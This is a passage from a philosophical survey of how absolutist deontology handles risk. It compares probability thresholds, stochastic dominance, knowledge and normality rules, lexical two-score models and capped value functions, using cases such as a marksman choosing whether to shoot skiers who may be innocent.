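Lee-Stronach proves a general result about such cases. He assumes that when someone must choose between two acts that do equal good, only the less wrongful one is permissible. Any theory that sets a fixed limit on acceptable risk and judges each act without regard to the alternatives violates this principle, because it forbids both acts when both exceed the limit. So the result also applies to a fixed threshold for each person. Hawley could add that when no option passes the first step, the agent should take the one with the lowest risk. That seems sensible, but whether an act is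 permissible would then depend on what else the agent could do, and Jackson and Smith would not count the theory as absolutist.

Hawley's defence arguably makes the problem of arbitrariness worse. If the threshold for the 52 skiers were 4% instead of 5%, the marksman could shoot only 40 of them instead of 51, and another 110 people would die. Nothing in the rule explains why the threshold should be 5% and not 4%.

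### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to derive a numerical threshold using stochastic dominance, a relation between options that involves the probabilities of their outcomes but does not multiply those probabilities by values. Yoaav Isaacs has suggested avoiding a numerical threshold by asking whether the agent knows that the act breaks no constraint.

Call the strength of a person's reasons for choosing an option, given all the facts, its *choiceworthiness*. Option O stochastically dominates option P if two conditions hold:

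1. For every level of choiceworthiness *x*, O is at least as likely as P to be at least as choiceworthy as *x*.
2. For some level *x*, O is more likely than P to be at least as choiceworthy as *x*.

Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the Tails ticket has any chance of paying $2. This is true even though the Tails ticket pays less if the coin lands heads.

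It is hard to justify choosing a dominated option, because the dominating option is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness. This gives cautious and reckless people alike a reason to choose the dominating option, as long as they prefer a given chance of something better to the same chance of something worse. The principle that one should not choose a dominated option is therefore much weaker than the rule of maximizing expected value, and an absolutist can accept it without having to say how much pleasure would outweigh a broken promise.

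### The possible promise

Tarsney applies the principle to the man with tickets to the big game who may have promised to help Petunia paint her house. Going to the game is worth +20 to him if he made no promise, and painting is worth +5. To represent an absolute duty, Tarsney borrows a model from Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, in which fulfilling the duty has a value of +∞ and violating it has a value of −∞. Suppose there is exactly a 0.5 chance that he promised:

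| | He promised (0.5) | He did not promise (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

To check for dominance, take each of the four values in turn, from worst to best, and ask how likely each option is to do at least that well:

| | At least −∞ | At least +5 | At least +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

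For each level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, and for two levels it is more likely. Painting therefore dominates, and he ought to paint. If the chance that he promised is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least +20, while painting has a 0.49 chance. Painting then no longer dominates, and the principle permits him to go to the game.

So the threshold is 0.5. Below it, stochastic dominance requires neither option, so a tiny chance of an infinitely bad violation does not determine which option is required, whereas in an expected-value calculation it would. Expected values may also be undefined, because every option seems likely to have some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one, and the calculation would then have to add +∞ to −∞.

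The same reasoning applies when the agent knows the facts but is unsure about morality. In a second version, the man was in hospital on a strong painkiller when he agreed by text message to help Petunia. He remembers what happened, but doesn't know whether a promise made in that state is binding. If he thinks the probability that it is binding is at least 0.5, painting dominates, as before. According to Tarsney, Catholic moral theologians had a similar rule, called probabiliorism, which permits a morally risky act only when the chance of wrongdoing is below a half.

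### Where the 0.5 comes from

The argument also works with finite values, so moderate deontologists can use it too. Tarsney gets the same threshold by assigning +9001 to keeping the promise and −9001 to breaking it. The argument depends on how the four outcomes rank, and it is enough that keeping a promise ranks above a free afternoon at the game and that breaking one ranks below painting Petunia's house without having promised to.

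The argument fails if the only merit of keeping the promise is that it avoids a wrong. Painting is then worth +5 whether or not he promised. Unless he is certain that he promised, the game still has some chance of being worth +20, so painting doesn't dominate. The threshold therefore rises from 0.5 to 1, which gives the lenient rule that a constraint applies only when a violation is certain.

Keeping a promise to a friend is plausibly a positive good, but it is less plausible that not killing someone is. If the marksman holds fire and the skier is innocent, ten people die and he has merely refrained from a killing. To get a threshold of 0.5, he has to rank this outcome at least as high as shooting a guilty skier and saving the ten. He might instead regard shooting a guilty skier as an absolute duty too, assigning +∞ to fulfilling it and −∞ to failing. But then he would be *required* to shoot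 whenever the skier is more likely guilty than innocent, even if the chance of innocence were 49%.

The threshold also changes when the agent is unsure about his other reasons. Suppose his team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose would be worth −10. Let *p* be the chance that he promised. Painting reaches at least +20 with probability *p*, while watching the game does so only if he made no promise and the team wins, which has probability (1 − *p*) × 2/3. The threshold falls to 0.4, the value of *p* at which these probabilities are equal. If the team had an even chance of winning, the threshold would fall to 1/3.

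Of the three defences, only Tarsney's answers the charge of arbitrariness, because it derives the threshold from a principle that people already have reason to accept. But this threshold depends on the alternatives, and even on the prospects of a sports team. Lee-Stronach cites it as an example of a context-dependent threshold, and argues that a theory with such a threshold is a covert version of the view that wrongness depends on the available alternatives.

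### Is 0.5 too lenient?

Tarsney acknowledges two problems with using stochastic dominance to set the threshold. It does not rule out convicting defendants who each have a 49% chance of being innocent, which is a terrible thing to do. In the simple cases, it also gives the same threshold for killing as for telling a white lie.

Tarsney answers in part that if consequentialist reasoning applies below the threshold, the results can be no worse than those of the best form of consequentialism. This won't reassure many absolutists, who became absolutists because they thought consequentialism gave the wrong results. A better answer is that the principle sets only a minimum. A risky act must at least be more likely than not to violate no constraint, and the deontologist can add a stricter requirement for killing. But the stricter requirement will need its own justification, so a threshold of 5%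 or 0.1% is as arbitrary as it was before.

Tarsney also mentions that dominance itself can yield a stricter threshold. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) showed that dominance becomes much more demanding when agents are very uncertain about value that their choice doesn't affect. Suppose that a safe act is worth 0, and that a risky act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Taken alone, neither act dominates, because the risky act is more likely to be worth at least 1 but less likely to be worth at least 0. Now add to both the same unknown background value, spread over a range far wider than 1,000. The likely gain of 1 slightly raises the chance of reaching any given total, but the small chance of losing 1,000 lowers it by about ten times as much. If extremely high and extremely low background values are not too improbable, the safe act is more likely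 to reach any given total, and so it dominates.

With enough background uncertainty, the threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero. It is also lower for more serious violations and higher when the safe option requires a greater sacrifice, as most people would want. But Tarsney does not work out what this means for deontologists or argue that they should have this kind of uncertainty about the choiceworthiness of their acts. If they should, then how sure a judge must be before convicting might depend on how unsure she is about matters unrelated to the trial, which would be strange.

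### Tarsney's answer to agglomeration

A threshold of 0.5 permits shooting both of the original skiers, since the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%, far below the threshold. But the same problem arises if each skier has a 40% chance of being innocent. The risk of killing an innocent person is then below the threshold for each shooting, while the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

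Tarsney responds with a principle called Minimalism. Under this principle, what a person may do in a single choice depends on the prospects of the options in that choice. A combination of choices is not assessed by its own prospects. If it is permissible or impermissible at all, that follows from the status of the individual choices. So if each shooting is permissible, shooting both is permissible, and the 64% figure is irrelevant.

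Deontologists already refuse to trade violations in one choice against violations in another. Most would say that a person must not lie now, even if lying is the only way to avoid a situation in which she would tell five equally bad lies. If they don't add up a person's violations over time, it is not obvious why they should add up her risks of violation.

Tarsney argues that the marksman makes two choices when one bullet would kill both skiers. He compares the case to one in which a mad ethicist offers someone four buttons, of which the person can use only one. Red sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, green steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to the charity GiveDirectly, yellow does both, and blue does neither. The person presses one button but still decides both whether to lie and whether to steal. In the same way, the marksman decides whether each skier lives,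 even if he carries out both decisions with one movement of his finger.

This answer fails if the marksman can't shoot the skiers separately. If he must either kill both with one bullet or spare both, he has one choice, with a 64% chance of killing someone innocent, and Minimalism forbids him to fire. He may therefore fire that bullet only if he could also have shot either skier alone, even if he never intended to. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive and admits to having no worked-out account of how to count choices, a gap that may be fatal to the proposal. The individual reading does better here because each skier has a 40% chance of being innocent whatever else the marksman can do.

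### A price for every absolutist

Tarsney accepts these costs because any absolutist who permits some risks will have to pay something similar. The argument is a series of small steps:

1. One agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people.
2. A thousand agents may each do this separately, with different potential victims. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%.
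3. One agent may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do all thousand acts at the same time, each with its own button.
5. She may use a master button that has the same effect as pressing all thousand.
6. She may press the master button even if the separate buttons don't exist.
7. She may press it even if she knows that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent.
8. She may press it even if she knows the names of the ten.

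At the end, the agent is permitted to kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. An absolutist who accepts the first step must therefore reject a later one, and the three defences reject different steps. Hawley has to reject step 3, where the agent has used up what Tarsney calls her lifetime "moral risk budget". Tarsney recommends rejecting step 6, which combines a thousand choices into one. An absolutist who applies the threshold to each person can accept every step through step 7, since each target still has only a 1% chance of being innocent, but must reject step 8.

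In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) groups all three defences with proposals on which agents should ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. Such proposals need a rule for which possibilities to consider together. With many targets, the probability that the first is innocent is low enough to ignore, even though at least one of them is almost certainly innocent. Hawley applies the threshold to the agent's whole plan, Tarsney to each choice, and Aboodi and colleagues to each potential victim.

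Applying the threshold to each victim separately has the clearest moral rationale, but Tarsney finds it extremely implausible to stop at step 8. The agent could then kill ten innocent people as long as she avoids finding out who they are. An absolutist could answer that courts work in a similar way. A judge who knows that about ten of a thousand prisoners are innocent may keep them all in prison, but if she learns which ten, she must release them. This is a good answer when the agent can spare the people she has identified. If she has only a master button, she can't spare them, so learning their names would make pressing it wrong even though it would make no difference to who lives or dies.

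## Replacing probability with knowledge or normality

The defences by Hawley, Tarsney, and Aboodi and colleagues all use a probability threshold. A defender of absolute constraints could drop the threshold and ask instead whether the agent knows that her act breaks no constraint, or whether a bad outcome would be abnormal.

### Acting only on what one knows

The knowledge rule comes from Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*. As Tarsney reports it, an agent may choose a morally risky option only if she knows that the option is not of a prohibited kind. So the marksman may shoot a skier only if he knows that the skier is guilty. Isaacs does not defend the rule as his own view. Lee-Stronach writes that he proposes it but ultimately does not endorse it, and Lazar notes the same. (In later work with John Hawthorne and Clayton Littlejohn, Isaacs took up a different idea, which limits how much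 lesser goods can add up to.)

In Tarsney's wording, the rule gives only a necessary condition for acting. For the rule to permit any act, a defender has to add that if the agent knows her act breaks no constraint, constraints give her no reason against it, and she can weigh its good and bad effects in the ordinary way.

The rule has some independent support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes knowledge as a prominent candidate for the standard that governs assertion, action and belief. Roughly, this standard means that people should act only on what they know. People often criticize each other in ways that fit this view. *Knowledge and Action* gives the example of a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. People may excuse him if he was confident that it was safe, but not if he was aware that he didn't know. They can blame him without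 first setting a threshold for the probability of infection.

Knowledge also differs from high probability because nobody can know something false. If the skier is innocent, the marksman doesn't know that the skier is guilty, however good the evidence looks, so the rule forbids the shot. Someone who always follows the rule will therefore never break the constraint, whereas someone who follows a 5% threshold may well break it.

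People can't always tell whether they are following the rule, which is a drawback. Two marksmen might have equally convincing evidence, yet the rule permits only one of them to shoot because the other's evidence is misleading. This makes the rule an awkward account of subjective permissibility, which was supposed to depend on the information available to the agent. A defender can reply that the unlucky marksman acts wrongly but, like the confident doctor, has a very good excuse.

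### What the marksman knows about the skiers

Suppose the marksman knows that the first skier is guilty and also knows that the second is. Many philosophers accept that someone who knows each of two things and puts them together knows both. If they are right, the marksman knows that neither skier is innocent, and so knows that shooting both breaks no constraint. The rule then permits the pair of shootings whenever it permits each one, whether he uses one bullet or two. Probabilities behave differently, since two 96% probabilities of guilt combine into a 92.16% probability that both skiers are guilty.

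The original example specifies only the probability that a skier is guilty. Whether the marksman knows that the skier is guilty seems to depend on where that probability comes from. If he overheard the skier planning the avalanche on the radio, and the 4% is the chance that he misheard or that the skier was joking, he may know that this skier is guilty, provided that knowledge is compatible with a 4% chance of error. But if he knows only that 96 of the 100 skiers on the mountain are murderers and that the other four have no idea of the danger they pose, he doesn't know that any particular skier is guilty, and the rule forbids him to shoot any of them.

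A 5% threshold applied to each potential victim would let him shoot all 100, even though he would know that he was killing four innocent people. An absolutist should therefore prefer the knowledge rule. The rule also fits the common view that a court should not convict a defendant on statistical evidence alone, such as the fact that he was in a prison yard where 96 of the 100 prisoners attacked a guard.

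Tarsney calls the knowledge rule a close cousin of the threshold view, provided that knowledge requires confidence above some threshold. If it does, the two-skier problem returns. If nothing less than 95% probable can be known, and each skier is 96% likely to be guilty, the marksman could know that the first is guilty and know that the second is guilty without knowing that both are. The rule would then let him shoot either skier but not both.

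To avoid this, a defender has to say that someone who knows each of several facts also knows that all of them are true, even when that is less probable than any one of the facts. Suppose someone knows a thousand independent facts, each 99.9% probable on the evidence. The probability that all of them are true is about 37%. On this view, the person can know that all thousand are true even though, on the evidence, at least one is probably false.

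Another response is to say that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1. Timothy Williamson holds in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that a person's evidence consists of what the person knows. On this view, if the marksman knows that a skier is guilty, there is no chance on his evidence that the skier is innocent, and the 4% was a mistake. But then he apparently ought to accept a bet that pays him a dollar if the skier is guilty and kills a million people if the skier is innocent, and hardly anyone would accept that bet on the basis of an overheard radio message.

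### Lotteries

A fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. A woman holding one ticket is 99.9999% likely to lose, but most philosophers who write about knowledge deny that she knows before the draw that she will lose. The principle about combining knowledge, which reconciled the two shootings, helps to explain why. Her reason for thinking that her ticket will lose applies equally to every other ticket. If that reason were good enough for knowledge, she could apparently know of each ticket that it will lose. By the principle, she could then know that all the tickets will lose, which is false.

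Suppose pressing a button will save ten people but will also draw a random number from one to a million, and an innocent bystander will die if the number is seven. Nobody knows before the draw that the number won't be seven, so the knowledge rule forbids pressing the button. It would still forbid this if there were a billion numbers, or if the button saved ten thousand people. For this kind of risk, the knowledge rule is as strict as the first rule Jackson and Smith rejected, which says that any chance of a violation makes an act wrong.

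A moderate who adopted the rule would face a milder version of the same problem. If her benefit threshold were a thousand lives, she could press the button to save ten thousand people but not to save ten, because she would be treating a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone as a certainty.

Many ordinary risks resemble lotteries. If a vaccine kills one recipient in a million and nobody can tell in advance who it will be, the nurse doesn't know that the next dose is harmless. A driver might claim to know that he won't kill anyone on his trip. But he may want to take the claim back when reminded that a few careful drivers will kill someone today and that nothing he knows sets him apart from them. If driving is a lottery too, a rule that permits only acts the agent knows won't kill anyone permits very little.

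An absolutist who limits the constraint to intended harm can let the nurse and the driver carry on. This doesn't help the marksman, who intends to kill. If there were a million skiers and he knew that exactly one was innocent, but not which, the constraint would still forbid him to shoot any of them.

The rule also gives no useful guidance when no option is safe, as with the pilot of the failing plane. Whichever landing she chooses, she doesn't know that it will kill nobody, so the rule forbids both. A defender could add, as Hawley could, that she should take the lower risk, but the rule would then need probabilities after all.

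### Risk as abnormality

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) uses abnormality instead of probability to decide which outcomes an agent may ignore, but still uses probability to compare the outcomes that remain. (He is not the Michael Smith who wrote with Frank Jackson.) He argues that decision theory can represent the view that some things have lexical priority, but he does not argue for that view. His main example is the claim that one life matters more than any number of mild headaches.

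On what Smith calls the *normic* account, the more abnormal an outcome would be, the lower its risk, and an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would call for explanation. Suppose someone makes a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. The car is in good order, and the driver is sober and awake. The normic risk of killing someone is low, because a death would have to have an explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. If the driver were drunk, a death would call for less explanation, so the risk would be higher.

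In that example, the normic risk and the probability rise together. But dividing an outcome into smaller pieces can lower the probability of each piece without lowering its normic risk. Smith imagines a person who walks unprotected into a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of catching a disease within the hour. Her chance of catching it in any given second averages one in 4,500. Someone who ignored every probability that small could consider the hour one second at a time and end up ignoring the whole risk of infection. The normic account doesn't let her ignore the risk in any second, because catching the disease in, say, the first second would need no more explanation than catching it at some point during the hour.

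To make this precise, Smith gives every proposition an abnormality rank. The most normal propositions have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The agent may ignore an outcome if its rank, given the act, is above some cut-off. The most important rule for combining ranks concerns the word "or":

rank(*X* or *Y*) = the lower of rank(*X*) and rank(*Y*)

The reasoning is that "*X* or *Y*" is true only if *X* is true or *Y* is true, so explaining it means explaining one of them. "*X* or *Y*" therefore never needs more explanation than whichever of the two is easier to explain.

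Suppose the marksman has overheard both skiers planning their avalanches. Let "the first skier is innocent" have rank 2, "the second skier is innocent" have rank 3, and the cut-off be rank 1. Both ranks are above the cut-off, so the marksman may ignore each possibility separately. The possibility that *at least one* skier is innocent has rank 2, the lower of the two ranks, so he may ignore that as well, and the two shootings are permissible together. The same holds for any number of skiers, provided he may ignore each risk separately.

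The permission also holds if a skier turns out to be innocent, since it depends only on the marksman's evidence. The pilot also gets sensible advice, which is to compare the probabilities of the two possible deaths and take the lower risk if neither death is abnormal enough to ignore.

### Ten million pills

Smith's example of a random draw uses a pile of 10 million identical pills. One is poisoned, and the others would cure a friend's headache. May someone pick a pill at random and give it to the friend?

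If she picks a pill, it has to be one of the pills in the pile, and that needs no explanation. So the outcome "the first pill or the second pill or …", for the whole pile, has rank 0. By the rule for "or", at least one of the individual outcomes must then have rank 0. She is choosing at random, so no pill would be more abnormal than any other, and they all have rank 0, including the poisoned one. She therefore can't ignore the poison at any cut-off, even if there were a billion pills. If a life has priority over any number of headaches, she must not give her friend a pill.

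The normic account therefore agrees with the knowledge rule about lotteries, but it gives a clearer reason for treating driving differently. Even if the drive to the pharmacy also has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone, the driver may ignore that risk because a fatal accident, unlike an unlucky draw, would need an explanation.

Smith uses this difference to answer a common argument in decision theory. Many people say they would never accept a gamble with any chance of death to win $10. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a tiny chance of death. Smith thinks the comparison is specious, because someone can consistently cross the street and refuse the gamble if being hit by a car would be abnormal and losing the gamble would not be.

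This matches the way many people think about the two choices, but it is harder to defend to the person at risk. With a billion pills, a random pill is a hundred times less likely to kill than a drive with a one-in-10-million risk. Anyone facing one of these risks would presumably choose the pill, yet Smith's theory permits the drive and forbids the pill. Whether a death would have a special explanation makes no difference to the victim. The absolutists whom Aboodi and colleagues defend base constraints on what each potential victim can object to. On that view, it is unclear why someone could object to the smaller risk but not to the larger one.

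### Abnormal but almost certain

The rule for "or" causes a different problem when there are very many risks. Take Huemer's million convictions, each with a one-in-20,000 chance of error. Suppose the evidence always makes a mistake abnormal, so that each wrongful conviction would need its own explanation, such as a lying witness or a laboratory mix-up. Let each mistake have rank 2 and the cut-off be rank 1.

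Each judge may then ignore the possibility of a mistake. But "at least one of the million is innocent" also has rank 2, so those who run the courts may ignore that too. With 50 innocent prisoners expected, the chance that there are none is far less than one in a billion billion if the mistakes are independent. An absolutist about punishing the innocent would be ignoring something practically certain to happen. Smith acknowledges that his theory can treat a high-probability outcome as negligible, and calls this "troubling".

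He could insist that the ranks are right, since every wrongful conviction would need an explanation. But nobody would be puzzled to learn that a million trials had produced some wrongful convictions. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object to the normic account partly on the grounds that risks do add up. Smith replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) that reinterpreting the account avoids their criticisms to an extent. Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three objections to a closely related theory. Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines some possible modifications.

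In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith points out that his theory permits people to ignore abnormal outcomes but does not require them to. This won't satisfy an absolutist, who thinks the state may not ignore 50 innocent prisoners. Smith also suggests a more demanding cut-off when the stakes are high. But a cut-off of rank 2 would also apply to the individual trials, because a single mistake has the same rank as "at least one mistake in a million". A judge who thought the constraint absolute could then convict nobody. If the cut-off were rank 2 for the state and rank 1 for each judge, every conviction would be permissible but the whole series would not, which is the conflict the example of the two skiers was meant to show.

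The knowledge rule has consistent but unwelcome implications for the courts. If 50 of the prisoners are innocent, no judge knew that those 50 were guilty, so their convictions were impermissible even though the judges couldn't have told those cases apart from the rest. The state can't know in advance that a million convictions will include no innocent person. If setting up the courts counts as a single act, and the constraint covers mistakes the state foresees, the rule forbids it.

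## Absolute constraints inside decision theory

Other defenders of absolute constraints keep the probabilities and change the values assigned to outcomes. They want to score outcomes so that someone who maximizes expected value will never knowingly kill an innocent person for the greater good, but may still drive to work despite the small risk of killing someone. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele asked whether decision theory has a built-in bias towards consequentialism. They argued that it can accommodate plausible versions of the other ethical theories, but that some versions fit less easily.

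### Infinite disutility

Enough good can outweigh any finite disvalue, so the obvious way to represent an absolute constraint against killing is to give a killing a value of −∞. Tarsney used this value for a broken promise. Smith considers giving it to a death, to represent his example of a life that matters more than any number of headaches.

Smith applies this to the case of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Any of three medicines would cure the disease, but each might cause a fatal reaction, with a probability of 0.2 for the first, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. The doctor should obviously use the third. But if a death has value −∞, all three medicines have the same expected value, and so does leaving the patient to die.

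A theory like this permits all four options, because expected value theory permits any option unless another has a higher expected value, and these four are tied. Lee-Stronach calls this the permissiveness problem. Outcomes tie in the same way. Killing two people and killing one are both worth −∞, so a person who had to do one or the other would be permitted to do either.

Infinite values also conflict with an axiom of standard decision theory called *continuity*. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. According to continuity, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a day on which nothing goes wrong, B a headache and C a death. Then some chance of death, perhaps a tiny one, is no worse than a headache. Anyone who thinks avoiding even the smallest chance of a death takes priority over headaches has to reject the axiom. Smith thinks rejecting it is respectable,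 since many people would refuse to risk a terrible outcome for a minor benefit at any odds.

### Two scores instead of one

A better model gives each outcome two scores, one for whatever has priority and one for everything else. The second score matters only when the first scores are equal, as with letters in alphabetical order. If a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), a million headaches come to (0, −1,000,000), which still ranks above one death because 0 is greater than −1. The expected value of an act is also a pair, made up of the probability-weighted average of each score.

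| Option | Chance of death | One score | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medicine | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medicine | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| No treatment | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

The model now ranks the third medicine best and two deaths as worse than one. It also doesn't have to treat a death as infinitely worse than a headache. On Smith's reading, headaches don't count until people have taken appropriate precautions against deaths.

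An absolutist can represent an absolute constraint against killing by putting killings of innocent people in the first score and everything else, including the lives a killing would save, in the second. No number of rescues can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person.

Unfortunately, a tiny difference in the first score also overrides any difference in the second. If driving to the pharmacy is slightly more likely to kill someone than staying at home, the driver must stay at home, no matter how many headaches the painkillers would cure. Two acts rarely have exactly the same chance of killing someone, so the second score would almost never matter. In a passage that Barrington quotes, Shelly Kagan imagines people who "have to stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move" for fear of killing someone.

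### Ignoring small risks

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) keeps the two scores and adds a rule for ignoring small risks. In his example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the extra speed, but the official believes no amount of enjoyment could justify a pedestrian's death. So public safety goes in the first score and passenger satisfaction in the second.

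If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would lower the first score by 1,000. If she keeps the old limit, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, which would lower it by 2. The expected first score is −1 with the new limit and −0.9 with the old one, so she must keep the old limit, even though the new one is 99.9% likely to do no harm.

Under Lee-Stronach's rule, she ignores any possible outcome of an act that is too unlikely compared with the act's most likely outcome. If the cut-off is odds of 1 to 99, she ignores the 0.1% chance of carelessness but not the 45% chance, so she raises the limit.

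The cut-off is meant to vary between decision-makers. Each should use the one that would work best as a general policy, given the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. Officials who took every dubious conspiracy theory into account, for example, would probably make worse decisions about public safety. Choosing the cut-off this way answers the charge of arbitrariness better than simply picking 5%.

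But the speed-limit example makes the rule look dangerous. If each unit in the first score is one death, the official has ignored a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, and her decision raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 1. Lee-Stronach says his numbers are more or less arbitrary, and he could reply that the cut-off should be stricter when a thousand lives are at stake. But then the official would have to consider the thousand deaths to decide whether she may ignore them.

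The justification also depends on human limitations. Lee-Stronach concedes that someone who could handle tiny probabilities without difficulty would have no reason to ignore them, so the original problem would return for that person. Smith thinks that even an ideal agent may need to ignore some risks, because otherwise every decision would be a matter of life and death, and minor harms such as headaches would never count.

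Smith also objects that Lee-Stronach removes unlikely outcomes before the calculation begins. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the agent ignores anything below 0.001. Then she learns that the first outcome won't happen. The third now has a probability of 0.01 and should count again, but if she has already deleted it, the model gives her no way to restore it. Smith therefore keeps every outcome in the model and writes the instruction to ignore unlikely ones into the decision rule.

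### How to divide up the outcomes

Any rule for ignoring unlikely outcomes needs a list of outcomes, and what the rule permits can depend on how finely the list divides them. Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have absolute duties not to kill civilians and who ignore outcomes with a probability below 0.3%. Each wants to test the same type of missile, which has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians inside or one with 101. If Doris lists these as separate outcomes, each has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and her duty doesn't rule out the test, while Boris's duty rules out his.

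Boris has one bad outcome to consider, with a probability of 0.4%, so he may not fire. Doris has two, each with a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and may fire. This difference between the buildings can't plausibly matter so much. As with Smith's hour in the quarantine facility, the rule could even let someone ignore a very large risk.

A natural response is to lower the threshold when there are more outcomes. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray. That is low enough to ignore, so he may fire. Suppose a successful test will also win him one of a thousand equally likely prizes. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.1%, and under the old threshold Morris would have to ignore every possible outcome of firing. But if the threshold is low enough to count the prizes, the malfunction also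 counts, because it is more likely than any one prize. Adding the prizes therefore means that Morris may no longer fire.

Lee-Stronach's rule never lets an agent ignore every outcome, because it always keeps the most likely one. But which outcomes she may ignore still depends on how they are divided. Suppose an act has a 0.8% chance of killing someone and a 99.2% chance of doing no harm. The odds of killing against no harm are 1 to 124, so with a cut-off of 1 to 99 the agent may ignore the killing. If she divides the harmless outcome according to whether a coin on the other side of town lands heads, each half has a probability of 49.6%. The odds of killing against either half are 1 to 62, so she has to take the killing into account. Smith proves more generally that, given a rich enough set of possibilities, one can pick any outcome with some chance of happening and divide the others so finely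 that the agent ignores all of them.

Lee-Stronach answers that the moral theory must determine how to divide the outcomes. If the official is worried that certain groups, such as children who are out at weekends, will bear an unfair share of the danger, she should list the risk to each group separately. If she cares only about whether anyone dies, she should combine them. This is reasonable, and it matches the disagreement over whether the marksman should consider each skier or the pair. It also suggests that Doris, whose duty is to avoid killing civilians, should combine every outcome in which she kills some.

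Barrington agrees that looking at the total probability of violating a duty would solve the problem of division. But a threshold for that total raises the same problem as in the case of the two skiers, since it could permit each shooting but forbid the pair. Smith instead avoids the problem of division by using abnormality to decide which outcomes to ignore.

### What else gets ignored

Combining outcomes does not answer another of Barrington's objections, which is that people who ignore a risk also ignore exactly how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

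Suppose a clinician may ignore any risk below one in 500,000 of killing a patient. The standard dose of a vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical turns the dose pink and makes it a hundred times as dangerous, with no benefit to anyone. The pink dose's risk, one in a million, is still below the threshold, so the clinician ignores both risks and regards the doses as equally good.

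The obvious repair is to put the threshold between the two risks, but this lets a new option reverse the order of two old ones, which it should not do. With a threshold of, say, one in 50 million, the clinician has to use the standard dose. If a blue vaccine with only a one-in-a-billion risk then becomes available, the threshold has to fall below one in 100 million to make blue the only acceptable choice. The standard dose, which previously ranked above giving no vaccine at all, now ranks below it.

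Barrington's other example concerns how bad the harm would be. A driver can take an ordinary car or one with a device that will set off the world's nuclear weapons if she hits anyone. The chance of hitting someone is the same in both. If that chance is above the threshold, she may drive neither car, and if it is below, she has no reason to prefer the ordinary one. But there ought to be some probability at which she may drive the ordinary car and not the other. I see no good way to defend a rule based only on probability against this objection.

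Under Barrington's own proposal, *filtered maximization*, the agent multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability and adds up the results for each act. The agent then rules out any act whose total is too bad and maximizes expected value among the rest. Hawley's rule also has two steps, but its first step depends only on how likely a violation is. Barrington's first step can rule out the nuclear car and still allow the ordinary one. The clinician will choose the standard dose at the second step, because small risks still affect expected value.

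### Putting a ceiling on the good

Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), defend absolutism using ordinary expected utility theory. They cap the total value of the lesser goods, so they need neither infinite values nor a rule for ignoring risks. D. Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) also addresses this strategy.

Suppose that the value of saving lives approaches 100 as the number of lives grows but never reaches it, and that killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Then a certain killing is never justified, however many lives it saves. But a 5% chance of killing has an expected value of only −50, which saving enough people would outweigh. In general, a risk of 10% or more is never justified, while any smaller risk is justified if it saves enough people.

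How much good a given risk requires depends on how quickly the value approaches the ceiling. One simple formula makes saving *n* lives worth 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ):

| Lives saved | Value | Greatest justifiable risk of killing one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 65.1 | 6.5% |
| 20 | 87.8 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 99.997 | just under 10% |

This model handles the cases that the earlier ones could not. The pink vaccine has an expected disvalue of 0.001, compared with 0.00001 for the standard dose, so the clinician has a reason to use the standard dose. If there is no upper limit on how bad killings can be, the nuclear car is far worse than the ordinary one. Someone could still ask why a killing should have a disvalue of 1,000 and not 2,000, which would halve the greatest justifiable risk. But crossing the 10% threshold no longer makes a sudden difference, because the case for running a risk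 weakens steadily as the risk grows.

### The case against ceilings

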